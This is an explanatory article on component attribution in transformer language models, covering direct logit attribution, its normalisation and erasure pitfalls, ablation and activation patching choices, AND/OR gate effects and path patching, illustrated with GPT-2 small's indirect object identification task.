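# Component attribution in language models: finding the attention heads and neurons responsible for a prediction

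## What does it mean for a component to be responsible for a prediction?

Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the language model GPT-2 small predicts that "Mary" comes next. Component attribution aims to identify which internal parts of a model are responsible for such a prediction, and how much each part contributes. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used this kind of sentence as a test case and called the task indirect object identification (IOI), since the right answer names the person who receives the drink. The task can be solved by choosing whichever of the two names is not the subject of the last clause. The model consists of well over a hundred million numbers, grouped into units that run in a fixed order, with no readable statement of this rule. The question is which of those units produce "Mary" rather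 than "John", which also appears in the sentence. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) lists auditing models and editing them reliably among the reasons for identifying these units.

### How GPT-2 small gets from a prompt to a next word

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. At each token position it keeps a vector of 768 numbers, which starts out as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. Twelve layers then process these vectors in turn, and each layer adds its output to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Much of component attribution rests on the paper's observation that the final vector is the sum of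 the original encoding and every layer's output. A later layer can remove something from the stream only by adding its negative.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part consists of 12 attention heads, units that copy information from some token positions to others. A head does two things, which Elhage and colleagues show to be separable. It computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions, and is said to "attend to" the tokens that get high weights. It also applies a fixed transformation to the information it copies from those positions and adds the result to the stream at its own position, which is what the head "writes". Knowing where a head attends is therefore not enough to know its effect on the prediction. Two heads at the end of the prompt might both put nearly all their weight on "Mary", but one might write a vector that raises the score of "Mary" and the other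 a vector that lowers it.

The other part of the layer, a feed-forward network or MLP, has 3,072 neurons and works on each position separately. Each neuron computes a single number from the vector at that position, then adds its own fixed output vector, scaled by that number, to the stream. Going by the sizes in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), GPT-2 small has 36,864 such neurons and 144 attention heads. The neurons' contributions also add up. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) used this to score each of the 3,072 neurons in one layer, and found that many of them contributed to comparing two years.

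After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the final position and converts it into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their total gives probabilities, so the difference between two logits determines the ratio of the two probabilities. If "Mary" has a logit of 15.0 and "John" 11.5, the difference is 3.5 and "Mary" is about 33 times as probable. A component that adds 2 to both logits, perhaps because it responds to places where some name should follow, leaves the difference at 3.5. A component that adds 1 to "Mary" alone raises the difference to 4.5 and the ratio to about 90. Over 100,000 indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small. The correct name had a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but its probability averaged only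 49% because the model also gave probability to other continuations.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) argue in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the logit difference is a better measure than the probability for a model whose components add their outputs together. A component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit, but the same addition of 2 may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started. They also point out that the logit difference can grow because a change lowered the wrong answer's logit without raising the right one's. Checking both logits separately would reveal this.

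### Scores as forecasts of ablations

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) formally defined component attribution in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. They look for a simple function that predicts how a model's output would change if someone intervened on its components. They set aside the trivial answer that the components produce the output by running exactly as the model's code prescribes, since this is true but doesn't explain anything.

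Take a model with a set of components C, an example z (here, the prompt together with its right answer) and a number that measures the model's output on z, such as the logit difference. The counterfactual function f(z, C′) is the value of that number after an analyst ablates the subset C′, which means overwriting those components with zeros, noise or some other stand-in. This function answers every possible question about ablations on z. It is also far too large to tabulate, since 144 heads alone have about 2 × 10^43 subsets. Component attribution replaces it with a sum:

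f(z, C′) ≈ b + the sum of wᵢ over every component i that is not in C′

Here b is a constant, and each component has one score, wᵢ, which is an estimate of how far the output would fall if that component were ablated. Shah and colleagues fit the scores by regression on the results of many random ablations.

Figures from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) happen to fit this formula well. The paper splits a model's weight matrices into small subcomponents. On a prompt with an open angle bracket, the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Ablating one subcomponent lowers that to 0.158, ablating another lowers it to 0.243, and ablating both lowers it to 0.046. The two separate losses of probability add up to 0.69, which is more than the original 0.547. In log-odds (the logarithm of the odds for the closing bracket against all other tokens together), the separate losses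 are about 1.9 and 1.3, which add up to the joint loss of about 3.2. Effects in a transformer need not add this way. Shah and colleagues describe the linear form as a misspecification that nevertheless predicts well, and when components can substitute for one another, no single set of scores will reproduce the effect of every ablation.

Under this definition, the analyst chooses which output to measure, which stand-in values to use, and what to count as a component. Shah and colleagues allow a component to be anything from a whole attention block to a single parameter, and researchers still disagree about the right unit.

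Similar scores exist for things outside the model. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) compare component attribution with feature attribution and data attribution. Feature attribution scores parts of the input, so in the example it would score each token of the prompt, presumably giving the second "John" a large score. Data attribution scores training examples, and would identify which of GPT-2 small's training documents lead it to answer "Mary". Zhang and colleagues argue that the three fields reinvented much the same techniques: perturbing the items, taking gradients, or fitting a linear model. Properly testing a training document's influence takes much more computation than testing a component, because it means retraining the model without the document rather than running the finished model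 once more. The methods can also give different answers about bias, since feature attribution may show no reliance on a sensitive attribute even when component attribution finds neurons that encode a biased pattern.

Responsibility is in one respect harder to define for components than for documents. Deleting one document leaves the others unchanged, but ablating an attention head changes the input to everything that runs after it. A component can therefore matter a great deal to a prediction without contributing to it directly, which makes the word "responsible" ambiguous.

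### Four meanings of "responsible"

Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit small enough to check each meaning of "responsible" by hand. In a toy model, only two components matter for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words and raises the logit of "Prize".

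A component can be responsible for a prediction in the sense that its output to the residual stream directly raises the correct token's logit. The neuron is responsible in this sense, but the head is not, because its output affects the logit for "Prize" only through the neuron.

A component may also be necessary, meaning that the behaviour breaks without it. We can test this by running the model on "Nobel Peace" and overwriting one component's activation with the value it takes on random words. Overwriting either the head or the neuron makes the prediction fail, so both are necessary.

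To test sufficiency, an analyst does the opposite experiment, running the model on random words and inserting a single activation saved from "Nobel Peace". Inserting the neuron's activation restores the prediction "Prize", but that activation already includes the result of what the head did. Inserting the head's activation does not restore it, because the word "Peace" is still missing. More generally, if an output requires both A and B, each is necessary and neither is sufficient. If either one is enough, each is sufficient and neither is necessary, so ablating them one at a time will reveal neither.

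Lastly, a component may carry the information that distinguishes this prompt from another. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between the two prompts reveals components that depend on which politician is named. It doesn't reveal a component that detects that the next word should be a country, because that component behaves the same on both prompts. Similarly, if the second prompt in the toy model keeps "Nobel" and changes only "Peace", the head's output stays the same, so the head looks irrelevant even though the prediction depends on it. This kind of attribution explains why the model gave one answer *rather than* a specific alternative. The logit difference makes the same kind of contrast, so it can explain why the model favors "Mary" over "John" but explains little about why it predicts a name at all.

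Published definitions also vary. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a study of how models match verbs to subjects, a component is sufficient if exchanging its activations between a singular and a plural sentence shifts the predicted verb accordingly. In *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), a set of parameters is sufficient if it produces the behaviour with the rest of the model switched off. The second standard is much harder to meet. A single neuron can pass the exchange test because the intact model around it supplies everything the two sentences have in common. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue more broadly that results are hard to compare because different papers use the same word for different quantities. They want researchers to state exactly which quantity they estimate and by what intervention.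 On their account, an ablation supports a claim about what that edit does on the prompts tested, but does not show that the behaviour resides only in the ablated component.

### From mediation analysis to circuits

Experiments of this type entered the study of language models through causal mediation analysis, a method for separating the routes by which a cause produces an effect. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also give patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for them may affect the disease too. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used the method to study gender bias in GPT-2, treating attention heads and neurons as intermediate steps, like the aspirin. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised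 the ratio to 13.1. The total effect of the substitution is the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure the indirect effect, the part that passes through one component, they kept the original sentence and set only that component to the value it takes on the altered sentence. To measure the direct effect, they altered the sentence and held the component at its original value.

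On a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, they found that intervening on 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had as much effect as intervening on all of them. This was early evidence that a few components might account for most of a behaviour. Two of their terms can mislead readers of later work. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the vector that each layer outputs, not MLP neurons. Their "direct effect" is the part of the input's influence that bypasses the component, while Wang and colleagues use the phrase for a component's influence on the output that doesn't pass through any other head. Most work on circuits follows Wang and colleagues' usage.

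A list of important heads leaves out how they work together. Elhage and colleagues studied this in 2021 in very small transformers with attention heads but no MLPs. A year later Wang and colleagues extended mediation analysis from single components to chosen routes between them, and used it to explain how 26 heads in GPT-2 small perform the IOI task. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are units such as heads and neurons, and whose edges carry one unit's output to another. A circuit is a part of this graph responsible for some behaviour. To find out what a circuit does by itself, they ablate everything outside it and run what remains. A circuit is meant to explain behaviour across a whole family of prompts, whereas Shah and colleagues' scores each apply to one example.

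The definition has to take size into account because, as *Bigram Subnetworks* points out, the complete model is both necessary and sufficient for everything it does. An ideal circuit would contain only parts that the behaviour needs, but according to Heimersheim and Nanda, researchers seldom claim to have found the smallest one. Arora and colleagues don't fix a size. Their method learns to rank components, so the top ten, the top hundred and so on form nested candidate circuits. In 2026, they still describe attributing outputs to internal computations as an open problem. The benchmark they use to test their method still includes the IOI task, now on four models from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

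## How much does each component add directly to the answer?

Direct logit attribution measures how much each component's output directly adds to the logit of "Mary" relative to "John". It takes one ordinary run of the model and no ablations. Because the final residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs and the step from it to the logits is nearly linear, the logit difference splits into one term per component.

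### Projecting each output onto the answer

The model has an unembedding vector for each token in its vocabulary, and the token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the normalised residual stream at the last position. The logit difference is therefore the dot product of this normalised stream with d, the unembedding vector of "Mary" minus that of "John". A component's output favours "Mary" if it points along d, "John" if it points the opposite way, and neither if it is at right angles to d.

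Normalisation divides the stream by a measure of its size. In many recent models this is ρ, the root mean square of the entries, while GPT-2 subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation. The model also multiplies each entry by a learned constant, which an analyst can fold into d. For models that use the root mean square, Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, write the result as

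logit(right) − logit(wrong) = (d·e + the sum of d·aᵢ over all heads + the sum of d·mₗ over all MLPs) / ρ

Here e is the starting encoding at the last position, aᵢ is the output of head i there, and mₗ is the output of the MLP in layer l. Each term, divided by ρ, is one component's direct contribution. Because the formula is an identity, comparing its two sides also checks the code. In Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, Gao and Gao found that the two sides agreed to within 0.045 on average.

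This can be worked out by hand for a residual stream with two dimensions. Suppose the unembedding vectors are (3, 1) for "Mary" and (1, 2) for "John", so their difference is d = (2, −1). The starting encoding and three heads add up to a final stream of (7, 1), which has a root mean square of 5. Dividing by this gives logits of 22/5 = 4.4 for "Mary" and 9/5 = 1.8 for "John", a difference of 2.6.

| Part | Output | d · output | Direct contribution (divided by 5) | Actual fall in the logit difference if removed |
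|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting encoding | (1, 2) | 0 | 0.0 | −0.42 |
| Head A | (4, 0) | 8 | 1.6 | 0.36 |
| Head B | (4, −2) | 10 | 2.0 | 1.60 |
| Head C | (−2, 1) | −5 | −1.0 | −0.23 |
| Sum | (7, 1) | 13 | 2.6 | 1.31 |

Heads A and B push the logit difference towards "Mary", and head C pushes it away. The direct contributions always sum to the logit difference. GPT-2 small also has heads that push against the correct name.

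Dividing the model coarsely can hide contributions that oppose each other. If A, B and C belonged to one layer, that layer would score 2.6, and the total would hide C's negative contribution. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) reports a real case in which a model's last layer contributed only 0.7 logits. Splitting the projection direction into learned features showed that features for verifying and checking contributed 3.5 logits, mostly offset by other features, including those for "assume" and related verbs.

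*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) used a coarser division, into attention and feed-forward layers, to study why telling a model not to use a word can backfire. The feed-forward layers pushed towards the unwanted word by 9.7 logits when the model obeyed and 12.4 when it didn't. Attention pushed against the word by only 1.2 and 0.8 logits, respectively.

### The error from a fixed divisor

All components on a given prompt share the same ρ, so leaving it out changes the size of their scores but not their order. Wang and colleagues left it out when they projected head outputs onto names in GPT-2 small. They found that approximate corrections were complicated and gave similar results.

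A more serious error arises because the divisor ρ depends on every component. Direct logit attribution treats ρ as a constant, but removing a component changes the length of the stream and therefore ρ. The last column of the table accounts for this. Head A's output points in almost the same direction as the final stream, so the stream is much shorter without it. The divisor drops from 5 to about 2.2, which scales up what is left, and the logit difference falls by only 0.36 instead of 1.6. The starting encoding adds equally to both names, so it contributes nothing directly to the logit difference, yet removing it raises the difference to 3.02. The actual effects no longer sum to 2.6.

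Using only two dimensions exaggerates the problem because each part makes up so much of the stream, but the problem is still large in a real model. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) scored every attention head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 passages, once with the fixed divisor and once by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and normalising again. The average gap between the two scores was 49% of the average actual effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. This figure is for the logit of the correct next token. It may not hold for the difference between two names' logits, because anything that raises both equally cancels out.

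To confirm the cause, Baroni and colleagues replaced the divisors in GPT-2's normalisation layers with constants, one layer at a time, while fine-tuning the model. The gap fell to zero, compared with 58% in a copy fine-tuned for just as long with its normalisation intact. The altered models predict text almost as well as the originals but are more confident. Baroni and colleagues warn that the altered models' internals are similar but not identical to the originals'. An exact attribution in an altered model is therefore only indirect evidence about GPT-2.

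*READ* (2026), a study of a video classifier, corrects the projection instead of the model. Part of the projection direction lies along the residual stream. Writing along that part only lengthens the stream, and normalisation undoes this, so it should not count as a contribution to the answer. That part made up 32–44% of the projection direction in the video model. The paper's method removes it and averages the corrected direction over the whole change that a block of the network makes to the stream, because a typical block moves the stream by about 24% of its length.

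Some neurons seem to work mainly by changing the divisor. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines neurons in GPT-2 small's last layer that have unusually large output vectors but barely affect any logit directly. These "entropy neurons" write almost entirely in about a dozen directions, out of 768, that are nearly orthogonal to the unembedding vectors. Their output makes the stream longer, so the model divides everything by a larger number. This shrinks all the logit differences, which lowers the model's confidence in its answer but usually doesn't change the answer.

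Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss twice, once with the divisor allowed to change and once with it frozen. The two results did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They differed substantially for six entropy neurons, and in some cases freezing the divisor removed most of the effect. Direct logit attribution would give such a neuron a score near zero even though the model's confidence depends on it.

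### Components that act through later ones

Correcting the divisor makes the *direct* effect exact, but a component also affects the answer indirectly through later components that read its output. Direct logit attribution assigns each part of the answer to the component that wrote it last, so the head in the "Nobel Peace" example would score zero because it supplied its information earlier.

Gao and Gao measured both kinds of effect in Qwen3-4B. Their prompts contain example sentences with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", followed by a sentence for the model to label. They identified about ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers that find the examples of the matching class and copy their labels. With twelve examples, the average logit difference was 0.68. Attention in the last six layers contributed 0.66 of this directly, while attention in layers 21–29, which contain the reader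 heads, contributed 0.14. The late MLPs contributed −0.11.

These numbers understate the readers' importance. On a related set of prompts, Gao and Gao then changed one example sentence to the opposite class, which lowered the logit difference by 1.80. Copying just twenty readers' outputs from the changed prompt into a run on the original lowered it by 1.08, or 60% as much. When they also stopped the last six layers from responding to the copied outputs, the drop shrank to 0.39. Only about a third of these readers' effect therefore reached the logits directly, and the rest passed through later heads and MLPs.

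*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) ranks these indirect routes as a worse source of error than normalisation, especially for heads in early layers. A later head can amplify or cancel what an earlier one wrote, or reverse the sign of its effect. A later MLP can turn an output unrelated to the answer into one that favours it, and projecting the original output would not reveal this.

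Wang and colleagues measured a head's "direct effect" by path patching, which replaces the head's output only along chosen routes. Their measure includes effects that pass through later MLPs, so a head could have a sizeable direct effect in their sense and a direct logit attribution of zero.

### Outputs that later components erase

A high score can also mislead. The residual stream has limited capacity, and Elhage and colleagues speculated that some components free up space by deleting what earlier ones wrote. They delete an output by adding its opposite, so both remain in the sum. Direct logit attribution then gives the earlier component a large positive score and the later one a large negative score, although together they add almost nothing to the answer.

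Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of later heads erasing an earlier head's output in GELU-4L, a four-layer language model. They measured how much of each component's output remained at later points in the residual stream by projecting the stream onto that output. The output of one first-layer head stayed almost fully intact until the third layer, where six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of it.

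The six heads might have written in the direction opposite to the first-layer head's output by coincidence, so Janiak and colleagues subtracted that output from the information the six heads copy, but left it in the stream itself. The six heads then mostly stopped erasing it. After their layer's attention, 91% of the output remained in the stream, compared with 12% in a normal run.

They next compared direct contributions to the difference between the model's top two predictions, across 30 samples of training text. The writer's contribution and the part of the erasers' contribution that depended on it had a correlation of −0.70. On average, the erasers cancelled about 61% of the writer's apparent contribution.

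Janiak and colleagues then built prompts to exploit the flaw. Some tokens, such as "bottom", "State" and "Church", happen to have unembedding vectors that align with the first-layer head's output. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model correctly gives "bottom" a higher logit than "top", and direct logit attribution attributes a significant share of this result to the head. They replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times. Its score for "bottom" hardly changed, so the head cannot have been using the sentence about the cupboard. The same held on three other prompts. When they did this to other heads with high scores on the four prompts, the scores changed sharply, as they should for heads that respond to the text.

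This is one head in one small model, so it doesn't show how common erasure is. But a negative score has at least two possible explanations, because the component may be providing evidence against the answer or removing an earlier component's output. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging scores over prompts with different right answers, so that a head that always favours "bottom" gets no overall credit. They also recommend checking the scores with activation patching.

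### Do high scores predict the effects of ablation and patching?

Gao and Gao ran such a check on the seven late heads with the largest direct contributions. They expected, based on the scores, that ablating all seven would lower the logit difference by 0.3 to 0.5. It fell by 0.16, and the confidence interval included zero.

The method did better in a larger comparison. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave Pythia-410M, a model with 384 attention heads, long strings of the letters B and C followed by a run of As. The prompt then asked the model to choose between the words "various" and "successful", neither of which is correct. They wanted to explain how much the logit difference between the two words changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150 out of 200. They repeated this with four orderings of the letters.

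Li and colleagues ranked the heads by how much their direct contributions changed between the two counts, without applying the final normalisation. They then tested the top heads as a group by ablation and patching. For ablation, they set the heads' outputs at the last position to zero, and a score of 1 meant that this removed the whole effect of the count. For patching, they replaced those outputs with their averages from the other count, and a score of 1 meant that this exactly reproduced the effect. They compared the results with those of a more compute-intensive search that adds heads one at a time, each time choosing the head that most improves the two scores combined.

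| Ordering | Heads | Top heads by direct contribution: ablation / patching | Heads from joint search: ablation / patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 1 | 0.92 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.97 |
| All Cs first | 12 | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.66 / 0.76 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.93 / 0.83 | 0.92 / 0.91 |
| Random | about 7 | 0.90 / 0.72 | 0.87 / 0.82 |

Random heads from the same layers scored below 0.1. The joint search did better than the simple ranking on patching and slightly worse on ablation, so the simple ranking lost surprisingly little. When Li and colleagues added the two scores together, the simple ranking also beat a ranking based on patching heads individually, in all four orderings. The individual-patching ranking used patching in only one direction, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

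They also drew 500 sets of heads for each ordering and added up the direct contributions in each set. These sums had correlations of 0.84 to 0.92 with the effect of ablating the set, and 0.76 to 0.88 with the effect of patching it. Even when the correlation is high, the scores can still be too large or too small, or rank some heads incorrectly.

The heads also mattered on a task without letter strings, in which the model read 16 short reports and answered whether more of them supported one state of affairs than another. The model's accuracy was 77%. Ablating eight heads that the joint search had chosen on letter strings, with "yes" and "no" as the two answers, lowered it by 8.2 percentage points. Ablating random heads lowered it by 0.8 points, and ablating heads chosen on the reports lowered it by 15.2 points. Both tasks used the same two answer words, so the heads chosen on letter strings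 might only help to write "yes" or "no".

The design favours direct logit attribution in two ways. Both the joint search and the individual patching covered only the 192 heads with the largest direct contributions, so neither could select a head in the bottom half that acts through other heads. Li and colleagues also intervened at the last position, where heads can write directly to the answer. When they edited the same heads at the positions of the letters, the effect of the count fell by at most 6%. The experiment therefore identifies heads that deliver the result at the end of the prompt, but not the components that track the Bs and Cs earlier.

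## What does removing or replacing a component show?

An analyst can measure a component's indirect effects by changing its activation and letting the rest of the model run. Later components respond to the change, so the result includes effects that direct logit attribution misses. In activation patching, the new activation comes from a run on a different prompt. The result depends on which activation the analyst inserts, which run receives it, and how the analyst measures the change in output.

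### The three runs

Take the clean prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A suitable counterfactual prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John". The analyst first runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations. Next, they run it on the counterfactual prompt and record the logit difference, still calculated as "Mary" minus "John". Finally, they run the counterfactual prompt again but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, score the result as

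effect = (patched − counterfactual) / (clean − counterfactual)

where each term is a logit difference. Suppose the clean run gives 3.5 and the counterfactual run −3.5. If patching one head raises the latter to −2.1, the head's effect is 1.4/7 = 0.2, meaning that it restores a fifth of the gap. A component that pushes against the right answer gets a negative score.

A single patch reveals little, so researchers usually repeat the patching across layers, token positions and pairs of prompts, according to *PatchLens* (2026), a tool that explains these methods to non-experts. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend first patching the whole residual stream at each layer and position, then patching smaller components where the effects are large.

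### What to put in the component's place

Patching from a matched prompt is one of several kinds of ablation. These kinds differ in how much information they remove, and some put the model in states it never enters on ordinary text.

| Replacement | Removes | Leaves | Unusual states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | The component's whole output | Nothing | Often, if the component's average output is far from zero |
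| Average over reference prompts | Whatever varies across those prompts | Whatever they share | Possibly, since no real prompt may produce the average |
| Value from a random prompt (resampling) | Information about the current prompt | Information about the wrong prompt | The value is normal but may conflict with other activations |
| Value from a matched counterfactual prompt | Whatever differs between the two prompts | Whatever they share | Less often, but still possible |
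| Random noise added to key tokens' encodings | An uncertain share of the information about those tokens | The rest | Often |
| Constant fitted to do the least damage (optimal ablation) | Information about the current prompt | Anything useful that a constant can supply | Less often, but still possible |

Zero ablation removes both a head's average output and the current prompt's deviation from that average, whereas mean ablation removes only the deviation (*Thinking Sparks!*, 2025). Later components may rely on the average as a constant, so removing it can do damage unrelated to the information under study. Wang and colleagues suspected this was why zero ablation gave noisy results in GPT-2 small.

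Other models may be less sensitive to whether activations are replaced with zeros or with averages. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared how much the two methods lowered models' accuracy on grammar tests. In five model families whose average activations were close to zero, including Llama and Mistral, the results of the two methods had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that ablating five heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on a set of maths word problems by similar amounts, 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages. Zero ablation remains common in recent work. For example, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it for its main experiments and repeats them with averages as a check.

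Replacing a component's output with its average over a set of prompts removes only the information that varies among those prompts. Every indirect object identification (IOI) prompt repeats a name, so an average over IOI prompts would still carry the information that some name appears twice. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts with three unrelated names. They also averaged separately for each sentence template, because the same position may hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

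Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement can harm the model. It may delete information that the model needs, or it may "spoof" later components by giving them false or contradictory information. For example, an activation resampled from a prompt about Alice may raise the logit of "Alice", which is a different kind of harm from losing track of Mary. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, try to isolate the harm from deletion by replacing the component A with the constant a* that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones on average:

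a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

M(X) is the model's normal output on a random prompt X, M(X, a) is its output with component A fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two outputs are. Li and Janson use gradient descent, usually starting from the average activation, to find a*, the constant that minimizes the average L. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can give a lower average L, because it must be either a constant or a random draw from a set of constants, and a random draw cannot do better on average than the best constant.

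On the IOI task, replacing the median component's output with the fitted constant did 11% as much damage as replacing it with zeros, 18% as much as resampling it and 33% as much as using its average. By Li and Janson's definition, the rest of the damage from those methods is spoofing. The fitted constants also ranked components similarly to matched counterfactual prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zeros. But a component that contributes the same helpful signal on every prompt scores zero under optimal ablation, because a constant can replace it perfectly. Optimal ablation is therefore good for testing whether a component carries information about the prompt, but not whether the model needs the component at all. The choice of ablation also changes how faithful the IOI circuit appears, and zero ablation and resampling give different results for some neurons.

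Another problem is that noise can apparently disrupt the mechanism being studied as well as remove information. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" in IOI prompts either by adding random noise to its encoding or by replacing it with "Mary". On clean prompts, the three heads that copy a name into the answer give "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on average. Swapping the name preserves this pattern with the names' roles reversed, but noise splits the heads' attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on the first "John". Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean outputs of four earlier heads that control this attention. This recovered the whole logit difference after a swap (a score of 1.04), but only 0.49 of it after noise.

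Noise can make a layer's effect look larger or smaller than swapping tokens does. When Zhang and Nanda studied how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, noise gave a peak in the middle MLP layers two to five times as high as swapping the subject did. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, swapping numbers in addition and subtraction problems gave a peak up to four times as sharp as noise did. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens where possible, because both prompts are then ordinary text.

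Even a swap can create an abnormal state, because it mixes activations from two runs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an example. Suppose a model's normal activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1, centred on zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre.

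If later layers ignore the abnormal part, it doesn't change the output. But Grant and colleagues also constructed a small network in which the abnormal part produces a misleading result. The network chooses class A over class B when the sum of three units is positive, and the third unit is zero on all normal inputs. Adding the average difference between the classes to a B activation changes the answer to A, as an analyst might expect. For one of the two B inputs, however, the answer changes only because this activates the third unit. The experiment seems to confirm a hypothesis about how the network recognises A, even though the network never recognises A that way. This example shows that such errors are possible, but it doesn't show how often they occur in language models.

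### Corrupting a clean run or restoring a corrupted one

The three-run experiment described above inserts a clean activation into a corrupted run to restore the behaviour, which researchers call denoising. Noising does the opposite: it inserts a counterfactual activation into a clean run and measures how much of the behaviour this destroys. Neither method requires random noise. As in the "Nobel Peace" example, denoising tests whether a component is sufficient for the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary.

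The two directions give different results when components interact. In a toy model, heads A and B each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one. A later component, C, combines their outputs into the model's answer. C might require both heads to output 1 (an AND gate), require at least one to do so (an OR gate), or average their outputs.

| C computes | Clean run | Corrupt A | Corrupt A and B | Counterfactual run | Restore A | Restore A and B |
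|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of A and B | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

A sweep of single corruptions therefore finds both heads of an AND gate but neither head of an OR gate, and a sweep of single restorations does the reverse. Either sweep finds both heads when C takes an average. Both sweeps find C in every case, because patching it changes the answer directly.

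Some automated searches corrupt components one after another and leave each one corrupted if the answer hardly changes. This causes a problem when either of two components, A or B, is enough to produce the answer, as in an OR gate. A search that tests A first discards it because B still works, then keeps B because A is gone. The resulting circuit performs the task but omits half of the mechanism, and the order of the search determines which half.

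In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) identify the gates by comparing the edges they find by corrupting with those they find by restoring. They classify an edge as part of an AND gate if they find it only by corrupting, and as part of an OR gate if they find it only by restoring. If they find it both ways, they infer that its effect adds to those of other edges. They checked this on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same component. For AND gates, removing one edge did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one did little damage, and for additive edges, removing two did much more than removing one.

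Chen and colleagues also compared the gates with the functions that Wang and colleagues had assigned to the heads. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, which suggests that those heads can substitute for one another. AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. The classification depends on how many edges each search keeps. If the corrupting search keeps many more than the restoring search, some additive edges look like parts of AND gates, so Chen and colleagues made the two searches keep about the same number.

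### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching changes the input to every component that reads the patched one. Path patching limits the change to chosen routes from one head (the sender) to a later part of the model (the receiver). It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the counterfactual prompt, saving the activations from both.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output taken from the counterfactual run and every other head's output fixed at its original value. Let the MLPs recompute their outputs, and record the input that the receiver would get.
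3. Run the original prompt once more, replacing only the receiver's input with the recorded one. Let everything after the receiver respond, and measure the change in the logit difference.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks any route through them. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the result is the sender's direct effect, as Wang and colleagues define it.

The receiver can also be the query, key or value input of an attention head. A head computes a query vector at its own position and a key vector at each position it can attend to. It gives more attention to positions whose keys have a larger dot product with the query, then copies information from those positions as value vectors. An earlier head can therefore affect *where* a later head attends by changing its query or keys, or *what* it copies by changing its values. Patching each input separately distinguishes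 these routes.

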